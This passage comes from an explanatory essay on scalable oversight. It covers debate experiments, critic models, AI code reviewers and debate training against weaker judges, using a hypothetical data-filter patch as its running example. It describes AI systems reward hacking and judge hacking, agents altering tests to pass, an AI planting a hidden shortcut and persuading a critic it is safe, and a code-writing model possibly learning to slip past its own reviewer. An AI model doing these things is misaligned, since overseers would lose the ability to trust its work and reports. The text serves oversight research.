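The hidden-text results are much less reassuring about the patch that shifts the classifier's scores, where the supervisor could hear both sides and still not know who is right. The closest evidence comes from the tasks where the judge could see everything, and debate helped little or not at all in those. Those judges were language models from 2024 or earlier, and a programmer may well follow an argument about code better than GPT-3.5 followed one about logic. But the hidden-text results can't establish that, because the judges in those experiments mostly needed to be shown the right passage.

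The critic can sometimes avoid the problem by offering a test instead of an argument. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to depend on evidence that the judge can verify, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. Running the old and new filters on a batch of borderline documents would show the extra ones passing, even if the supervisor didn't understand how the scores changed.

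If the supervisor can't follow the only explanation the critic can offer, the supervisor should apply Bowman's rule and stay at 50-50. In Khan's experiment, human judges' confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy. When the researchers dropped every verdict with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them rose to 94%. But those judges were weighing quotations from a story, and a supervisor who misunderstands the code may feel as sure as one who understands it.

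## Debates over problems the judge can read

The supervisor of the data filter can read every line of the patch, so the most similar experiments are those in which the judge can also see everything. Besides the discouraging 2024 tests of this kind, researchers have tried judges with no relevant skill, critics that may agree with the proposer, and AIs that settle the dispute between themselves.

### Non-programmers judging code

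*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024) describes an attempt at New York University to test debate across a very large gap in skill. Judges who had never programmed saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, one of them a wrong answer made up by GPT-4. They had to decide which output the function would produce. They heard either a debate over the two outputs or a consultant arguing for one output chosen at random, and they could use a search engine.

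Five judges took part in two small pilots. In the first, with GPT-4-Turbo and easy functions, they were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. In the second, with Claude 3 Opus and harder functions, they were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies. A difference of one or two verdicts is very weak evidence that either method works better. Both mistakes in the first pilot also concerned the same function.

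The AIs were bad at arguing for wrong answers. For example, one consultant had to argue that a function that counts sentences beginning with the word "I" would find one in the text "Hello world". When the judge pressed for a reason, the consultant appealed to the function's "abstract evaluative condition". Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy functions it sometimes switched sides and argued for the right answer. This happened less often on harder functions, but there the AI with the right answer also made many mistakes.

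Rein does not count the pilots as evidence against debate, because consultancy was partly a check on the experiment itself. If a liar arguing alone can't fool the judge, the AIs have no advantage over the judge, and an opponent has nothing to correct. That seems right, though it means the pilots are not evidence for debate either.

One judge, who was not very confident, believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. The consultant was right, but a competent liar could have been just as consistent. Judges rarely searched for anything, and some searched for the name of a variable, which means nothing outside the function. Rein had expected searches to matter because a good liar could in principle invent its own consistent version of the programming language. A commenter suggested that judges could have asked both AIs what to search for.

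### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem of models being bad at lying by not asking any model to lie. The proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. The critic, a second copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this setup with open consultancy.

The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program must pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid, where every cell must be right.

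They scored the judges by macro-F1 because plain accuracy rewards a judge who agrees with everything. Each verdict puts a solution in one of two classes, correct or incorrect. The F1 score for one class is

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *f* + *m*)

where *c* is the number of solutions the judge rightly put in the class, *f* is the number it wrongly put there, and *m* is the number it should have put there but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, given here out of 100.

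In the earlier example of 100 patches, ten of them bad, the supervisor who accepts them all gets an F1 score of 95 for good patches but 0 for bad ones, so the macro-F1 is 47. The supervisor who catches six bad patches and wrongly rejects nine good ones is slightly less accurate but has a macro-F1 of 70.

The table gives the results for five pairings of models. The judges' scores come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The critic's scores are approximations based on the paper's counts of the critic's right and wrong verdicts.

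| Debaters / judge | Task | Judge, solution only | Judge, consultancy | Critic's own verdict | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 74 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 86 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 73 | 79.1 |
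| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 74 | 73.9 |

Debate added about 14, 16 and 14 points over consultancy in the first three pairings and nothing measurable in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. As a share of all verdicts, false acceptances fell from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini, from 27.7% to 18.5% with Claude and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen models. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as under consultancy.

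That is a real improvement, but the judge still accepted many wrong solutions. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, so the judge accepted roughly a third of the wrong ones even after a debate. With Claude's puzzles, the judge accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who read the full debate. With the larger Qwen models, a single critique also cost about two cents per program, compared with six for a full debate. In the dispute about the filter, the critic produced its two web pages only after the proposer had replied. If it had included them in its opening statement, the rebuttals would have added little. Elasky and colleagues measured only single verdicts, and note that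 rebuttals might still be useful in training.

### How solid the gain is

For the larger Qwen models, debate's lead over consultancy depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through a test of its own. With simpler instructions, judges did better in consultancy and debate's lead fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With the original instructions and a judge as strong as the debaters, the lead was 3.3 points. With both changes, it was 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant. The debate score stayed between 83 and 85 throughout. The critic was therefore making up for a weak or badly instructed judge, and 7 points is the better estimate of debate's lead for this pairing of judge and debaters.

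Extra computation does not explain the gain, at least on code. A second consultant, who solved the problem independently, made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate on competition mathematics, where it beat consultancy in two of three pairings. But consultancy was a weak baseline, because judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its answer than with the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 with the answer alone, 68.2 in consultancy and 74.6 in debate, so for that judge the critic only offset the harm from the proposer's explanation.

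A researcher who had worked on zero-sum debates objected that macro-F1 could favour debate because it gives a higher score to a judge that spreads its verdicts more evenly between the two classes, even at random. Elasky and colleagues answered this objection well by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 10.8 points with Gemini, 10.9 with Claude and 7.6 with the larger Qwen models on code.

The same researcher also objected that a critic who may agree is not an adversary, and that the method is just a "scaffolded grader". This is harder to answer, because the proposers gave solutions they had reached themselves, so the experiment tests whether a critic helps with sincere mistakes. It is good evidence about a filter patch with an accidental 500-character shortcut, but much weaker evidence about a patch from an AI that is trying to hide the shortcut.

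### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to their two conditions: the critic must outperform the unaided judge, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

The table supports the condition about the critic. In the three successful pairings, the critic scored between 12 and 20 points higher than the judge with the solution alone. The gpt-oss critic scored about 6 points lower than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic scored about the same as its judge. It isn't enough for checking to be easier than doing, because all five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, and debate still failed for two of them.

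Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. In the successful pairings, judges had done so in at least 91% of the debates they judged correctly. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the consultancies it judged correctly but only 31% of the debates. When a critic was present, this judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

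In one successful debate, a program had to build a tree (a branching network of points) so that the sizes of its branches added up to a given total. The program accepted totals that were too small for any tree. Without a critic, the judge re-ran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic gave a formula for the smallest possible total. The judge confirmed the formula, wrote a test with three points, and found that the program built a tree with the wrong total.

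The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler program, which gave the wrong output when the input was 0. The critic pointed to that input but misreported what the program would print. The judge wrongly replied that the code handled 0 as a special case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

I find the evidence about checking less convincing than the evidence about the critic. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. If the critic is no better than the judge, careful checking adds little. The experiment also had only five pairings, and no human checked Claude's reviews.

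Judges who looked careful may also have been copying the critic. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores in debate were within about three points of the critic's, as they would be if the judges simply adopted its verdicts. For the larger Qwen judge, recall (the share of cases in a class that it labelled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop occurs because critics err on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly rubber-stamping, which would make them no safer than their critics.

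Checking can also introduce errors. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the larger Qwen judge overruled them because it imagined a bug that the line above prevented. Critics made similar mistakes, often after tracing the code incorrectly, and wrongly rejected between 3% and 11% of all the programs they reviewed. On the puzzles, they wrongly rejected less than 2%. These judges read the programs, but the filter's supervisor can run them, which would expose most imagined bugs of this kind.

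### Auditing the critic and the supervisor

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small set of cases with known answers before relying on debate. For the filter, suppose the company collects 60 earlier patches, 30 sound and 30 with known or planted faults. The supervisor and the critic judge each patch separately.

| Reviewer | Sound patches accepted | Faulty patches rejected | Macro-F1 |
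|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 58 |
| Critic alone | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 85 |

With these invented figures, the critic has a 27-point advantage that the supervisor could use. If the two scores were close, adding the critic would probably waste time, and longer debates would not help. Sixty patches are enough to detect a gap this large, but not one of three or four points.

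The company would then watch the supervisor review other patches with the critic's help. Some of the critiques should be wrong on purpose. A supervisor who runs the critic's example before deciding will usually notice that a false objection fails. One who rejects a sound patch because the objection sounds expert is relying on testimony. This part of the audit is important because a supervisor who just copies the critic will still score well overall if the critic is usually right.

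The audit should also look for an error that Elasky and colleagues call frame inheritance. In at least 89% of false acceptances on the puzzles, the judge had adopted the proposer's rule and checked only that the solution followed it. A supervisor would make the same mistake by confirming that the patch correctly computes a fingerprint from the first 500 characters, without asking whether 500 characters are enough to identify a document. Elasky and colleagues suggest having the judge compare the proposer's view of the problem with the critic's before deciding. They also suggest training or instructing critics to give small examples that make the program fail and to say which assumption would change the verdict.

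The known answers also need checking. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong programs with debate and 30% with the program alone. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to faults in the tasks and their tests, and a later review by AI models flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test passed only programs that gave nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but the test marked them as wrong.

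In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did no better than consultancy on a version of these tasks with corrected answers and on ARC puzzles. The judges were GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, and the debaters were slightly larger models from the same families. The company would therefore need to repeat the audit whenever it changed the critic, the supervisor or the kind of patch.

### When a little checking makes things worse

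In a small experiment from 2026, a judge who checked some claims did worse than one who checked none. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about fictional countries, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of these countries, but could ask another model whether the descriptions supported a particular statement.

| Questions the judge could ask | Liar's wins, 70B judge | Liar's wins, 8B judge |
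|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes, but that test covered only 39 debates.

The larger judge usually went wrong by asking about something the honest debater had said and getting a misleading "no". For example, the description recorded that one side had paid a penalty of iron. The judge asked whether it had paid "without dispute", which the description didn't mention. The model should have answered that the text didn't address this, but it answered "no", and the judge lost confidence in the honest debater. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and concluded that this debater was right.

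The misleading replies are partly a flaw in the experiment, and a better fact-checking model might remove them. Confirming something irrelevant is a more general danger because it can happen even without a hidden text. Suppose the proposer invites the supervisor to confirm that the filter clears its stored verdicts after every batch. The supervisor runs the test, finds that it does, and accepts the patch, even though the fault occurs within a batch. A supervisor with time for only one test should choose one whose result depends on whether the critic is right.

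### Letting the two AIs settle it

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes having two AIs try to agree instead of competing. The AIs begin with different answers. In each round, they look for the crux, the specific premise or step they disagree on. Each then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

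The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two AIs disagreed and one of them was right. The questions came from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science; SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects; and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), which contains very hard questions from more than 100 subjects. GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table averages the judges' accuracy over both pairs and both judges. Its last column gives the accuracy from always choosing the stronger AI's answer in each pair.

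| Questions | Judge alone | Two independent advisers | Debate | Resolving the disagreement | Stronger AI's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% | 69% |
| HLE | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% | 62% |
| All | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Resolving the disagreement was clearly better than debate, in which these judges did about as well as picking one of the two answers at random. Always trusting the stronger AI would have been slightly better still, but a judge may not know which AI is stronger. Jiang and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which each AI was right about half the time. In that version, resolving the disagreement averaged about 59% and debate about 42%, so the discussion seems to help the AIs find the truth.

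The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. The AIs agreed at least 96% of the time, and when they did, it accepted their answer in at least 99.5% of cases. The danger is that the AI with the right answer gives it up and both end up wrong, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. This happened often with GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), where final accuracy was below 40%. Stronger judges did about three to four points better with debate.

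Jiang and colleagues also prove that resolving the disagreement beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the AIs are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. They measure calibration with an average Brier score, which compares an AI's confidence in the right answer with whether it chose that answer. If both AIs have a final score of at most β, they agree on the truth with probability at least 1 − 8β. This guarantees better than even odds only when β is below 0.0625. The scores they report for different kinds of decision range from 0.068 to 0.549, so the proof offers little assurance about the models they tested.

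The method also assumes that both AIs are trying to find the truth. It could work well if the fault in the filter were accidental. The proposer might recognise the problem as soon as the critic mentioned pages with identical openings, and the supervisor would receive a corrected patch instead of a dispute. But if the proposer had added the shortcut on purpose, it would try to talk the critic out of the objection, and the supervisor would see two AIs agreeing that the patch was safe.

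## AI critics in everyday code review

Many software teams already use an AI critic. One AI writes a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a project's shared code. Another AI reads the change and comments on the lines where it suspects a fault, and a person decides whether to merge it. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, for example, a group of AI agents labels each finding by severity but does not approve or block the change.

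This is close to a one-round debate that ends with the critic's opening statement. The lack of rebuttals may matter little for a single decision, since Elasky and colleagues found that judges rarely changed their verdict after reading rebuttals.

However, the incentives differ from those in debate training. The reviewers described here were never trained to win a person's verdict against an opponent, and the AI that wrote the patch usually fixes a fault instead of defending it. The reviewer therefore has less reason to mislead the person, but it also has no opponent forcing it to get better at finding well-hidden faults.

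### Flaws in summaries

OpenAI tested an early version of this help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). People listed every flaw they could find in a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. This group found about 50% more flaws than people without help.

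The writers of some summaries planted a flaw and tried to make it hard to detect. People with help from a model found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without help. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, against 73% of those made without it, so people were not simply accepting whatever the model wrote. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws, which are the kind a saboteur's patch would contain.

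Larger models were better critics of their own summaries, but the measurements also suggest that models can sometimes tell that an answer is flawed without being able to state the flaw. This gap between detecting and stating flaws did not clearly shrink in larger models. Such a critic could warn the supervisor of the data filter that something is wrong but could not point to the line of code responsible.

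### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into short programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a good critique from one that only sounded good. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4.

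Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time for bugs ChatGPT had made, and over 80% of the time for inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They still wrote fewer comments than the model, and some did not know the libraries involved.

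CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. In another test, contractors started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques were about as complete as the model's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques by people alone. The contractors often deleted comments and added them less often, so they contributed mainly by checking the model's claims, as a judge does in a debate.

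McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. People who re-rated answers that had been called flawless, without seeing a critique, gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, but the result suggests that a critic can direct people to the answers most worth a second look.

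These experiments measured the quality of critiques, not whether a person with a critic accepts more good programs and rejects more bad ones. The programs were also short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines.

### What the laboratories report now

OpenAI's newer reviewer is part of Codex, its programming agent, and can read a whole project and run its code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it saw little beyond the changed lines. The reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

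Codex comments on 36% of the pull requests it wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people. Because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to get past its own checks. They say no clean, direct measurement of this exists, but they are reassured that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code as on people's. This is weak reassurance, because a fault that the writer and reviewer both miss produces no comment and so cannot affect the share of comments that lead to changes. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing time, its ability to find known faults also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

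In Anthropic's code review system, several agents search for bugs in parallel and then check the reported bugs to remove false alarms. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the system was introduced. The system finds issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, so the 2,000-line filter patch would probably get several comments. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

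In one case, the system found that a one-line change would have broken a service's login checks. Anthropic describes the fault as easy to miss when reading the code but obvious once pointed out. The same is true of the filter's 500-character shortcut.

Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true error rate may be higher because engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

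By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and a Claude reviewer was reading proposed changes before they could be merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. These bugs were hard to catch, since the company's engineers had missed all of them. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

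A review without comments can therefore be quite weak evidence that a patch is sound. Suppose 5% of patches contain a serious fault, and the reviewer catches a third of those and never raises a false alarm. A patch that passes without comment still has a 3.4% chance of containing one. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### More flaws or fewer false alarms

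A reviewer's recall is the share of real faults it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are correct. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. They could adjust the length of CriticGPT's critiques, but did not know which balance between recall and precision would help people most.

OpenAI chose to give up some recall for precision, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a high value of

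*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost it saves if it is, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the harm done by a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves three hours of work, checking it takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct.

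Less certain comments become worth making when one wrongly accepted patch can spoil a training run. If catching the fault saves 200 hours of work, a comment is worth making even if it has only a 0.4% chance of being correct. A reviewer set up for everyday code would leave out many suspicions that the filter's supervisor ought to hear about. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance between missed faults and false alarms with written instructions, but the supervisor has only one afternoon. If only one comment in 250 were correct, the supervisor would spend more than 60 hours checking comments for each real fault.

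A better reviewer can improve both precision and recall. Before commenting on the 500-character shortcut, for example, it can run the filter on two pages with the same opening to check whether the shortcut causes a problem. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the project, did better than GPT-5 on both measures.

They make the opposite choice when they train models to write code, where the automatic checks can be over-sensitive because a false alarm does not take up a programmer's attention.

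Nobody can measure a deployed reviewer's full recall, because nobody has a list of all the faults in real code. OpenAI tests its reviewer against faults that people have already confirmed, which leaves out any that both people and the AI missed. Testing on planted faults would help, as it did with CriticGPT, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account gives such results for the reviewers now in use.

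### What people do with the comments

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on 341 public Python projects. It counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked the discussion resolved, which does not prove that anyone changed the code. OpenAI counts only comments that led to a change, so the two sets of figures in the table are not directly comparable.

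| Reviewer | Code under review | Outcome counted | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Written by people, OpenAI's figure | Author changed the code | 53% |
| Codex | Written by Codex, OpenAI's figure | Author changed the code | 46% |
| Codex | Public Python projects | Someone marked it resolved | 54.8% |
| Cursor | Public Python projects | Someone marked it resolved | 67.2% |
| Copilot | Public Python projects | Someone marked it resolved | 72.9% |

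Results elsewhere can be much lower. Cynthia and colleagues cite work by Goldman and colleagues in which about 60–70% of AI comments stayed unresolved.

Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments on the Python projects received a reply, so about 27% of all the comments got neither a reply nor a resolution. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions with replies. In 114, the programmer had accepted the advice without marking the comment as resolved. In 112, the programmer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the AI was wrong.

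People were most likely to resolve a comment if it included replacement code, and less likely if it was long and complex. Replacement code is convenient for programmers who understand it, but a supervisor who could not have written the patch might accept the replacement without understanding it.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on public projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AIs alone reviewed 59% of the rest, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. People therefore left a review on about 16% of the total, although they may have read other changes and merged them without comment.

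People skip many reviews of pull requests, whether an AI or a person wrote the code. In projects with both kinds, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. Their comments differed more. About 26% of their comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI, such as to fix a failing check, compared with less than 2% on human-written changes.

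### Attention as the number of changes grows

OpenAI says engineers who use Codex merge about 70% more pull requests. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this overstates the gain in productivity, but someone still has to review the extra code. An engineer who spent the same time on reviews as before would have an eighth as much time for each line. Trębacz, in a talk on the same work, calls the point where AIs produce code faster than people can reliably verify it the "oh no zone".

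None of these studies measures how accuracy in code review changes as people review more patches. The closest evidence concerns a simpler task, in which a programmer approves or refuses each command an AI agent proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

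Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most manual approvals with the automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people approve a command in a few seconds, while the filter's supervisor has a whole afternoon. In normal use, people approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work. They may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, although some people who reject a plan may only want something different.

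*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that made human review optional. Three engineers, later seven, used Codex to build a product of about a million lines of code and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months. The agents review each other's changes and revise them until every AI reviewer approves. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce code much faster than people can read it, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up a lot of work. Optional human review is reasonable for an internal test product, where the team can fix a fault the next day. With the data filter, the company might not notice a fault until it had trained a model on the documents that the filter let through.

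## Training debaters against a weaker judge

Debate training rewards models, over many thousands of rounds, for winning a judge's vote against an opponent. AI reviewers in everyday use have never had to do this. The training tests the judge harder than any single review does, because the models learn to exploit the judge's errors.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A simple program can compute the reward when a task has an answer key, but most tasks don't have one, and a single attempt by an AI agent can be far too long for people to read quickly. Developers therefore have another AI model score the attempts, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect developers to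 use each generation of models to train the next this way.

Reward hacking means getting a higher score without doing the task better, and judge hacking is one form of it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote prompts to get higher scores from an AI judge. The judge gave high marks to explanations that contained certain technical terms, so the program made every explanation begin with a fixed preamble full of them.

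The damage may go beyond bad answers. Kenton and colleagues worry that if a coding agent often earns rewards by altering the tests it is supposed to pass, it may learn a general habit of getting around what its users want.

### Which errors training finds

Training does not exploit every weakness in a judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with AI judges, some of which often accept a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. A trick like this earns a reward only if the model happens to try it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the rates of these two events and call the result the trick's exposure.

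Their model made 256 attempts in each training step. A trick that appears in 1% of attempts and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. A trick that always fools the judge but appears once in 10,000 attempts earns one reward about every 39 steps, too rarely to have much effect on training.

The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and each time the first trick to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. These figures don't show how common hacking is in practice, because Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks in the model beforehand. The tricks took over only on hard problems, where a trick may be the only attempt that earns a reward. On easy problems, most attempts are right and earn a reward anyway. This is worrying for scalable oversight, which is meant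 for hard problems.

A critic could help by pointing out a trick before the judge gives the reward. The critic also learns during training, so it can respond to new tricks, while the judge stays the same.

### Earlier debate training

The first attempts to train debaters used stories that the judge could not read. One in 2023 did not clearly improve the judge's accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to debate, and judges became four percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a consultant in the same way did not improve judges' accuracy. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training, while the trained consultants mostly repeated their earlier quotations.

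However, each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so the experiment could not show whether training leads a model to give better answers of its own.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested this kind of training on competition mathematics. The proposer solves a problem, and the critic reads the solution and writes a short objection. Both are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the whole exchange and decides whether the proposer's final answer is right. The judge votes eight times. If the proposer wins six votes, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training changes the proposer and critic but not the judge.

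The judge solved about 66% of the problems when it tried them itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

They compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the proposer trained alone against the same judge. In the other, it trained alone with rewards from the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit.

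| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alone, rewards from the judge | 72.63% |
| With a critic, rewards from the judge | 74.74% |
| Alone, rewards from the answer key | 77.30% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

or 45%. This percentage is fragile because the whole gap is less than five points. If debate's true peak were 73.69%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the share would be only 23%. The upper limit also comes from a single training run.

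### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

When the proposer trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. When it trained with a critic, its accuracy rose more slowly, partly because only half of the training went into improving solutions, but then stayed near its peak.

The peak figures don't show this difference, because Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to find each peak. A developer who needs an AI judge has no answer key and sees only the reward, which keeps rising as the model gets worse, so they would not know when to stop. The 72.63% figure for training alone is therefore optimistic. Stopping late does much less harm with debate.

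Accuracy held up because the judge did. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Here *a* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *b* the wrong answers it rejects, *c* the wrong answers it accepts and *d* the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

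In the earlier example of 100 patches, one supervisor catches six of the ten bad patches and wrongly rejects nine good ones, which gives an MCC of (81 × 6 − 4 × 9) / √(85 × 90 × 10 × 15), or about 0.42. The supervisor who accepts everything is right 90% of the time but has an MCC of 0 by convention. MCC falls when a proposer gets wrong answers accepted or a critic gets right answers rejected, so it can reveal hacking by either side.

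When the proposer trained alone, the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training to look for the cycles of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for roughly the first 40%. Both then levelled off, without clear cycles.

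### What the models learned to do

In one of the problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. A proposer that had trained alone assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. Any of letters 1 to 7 might also remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the letter may arrive later in the afternoon.

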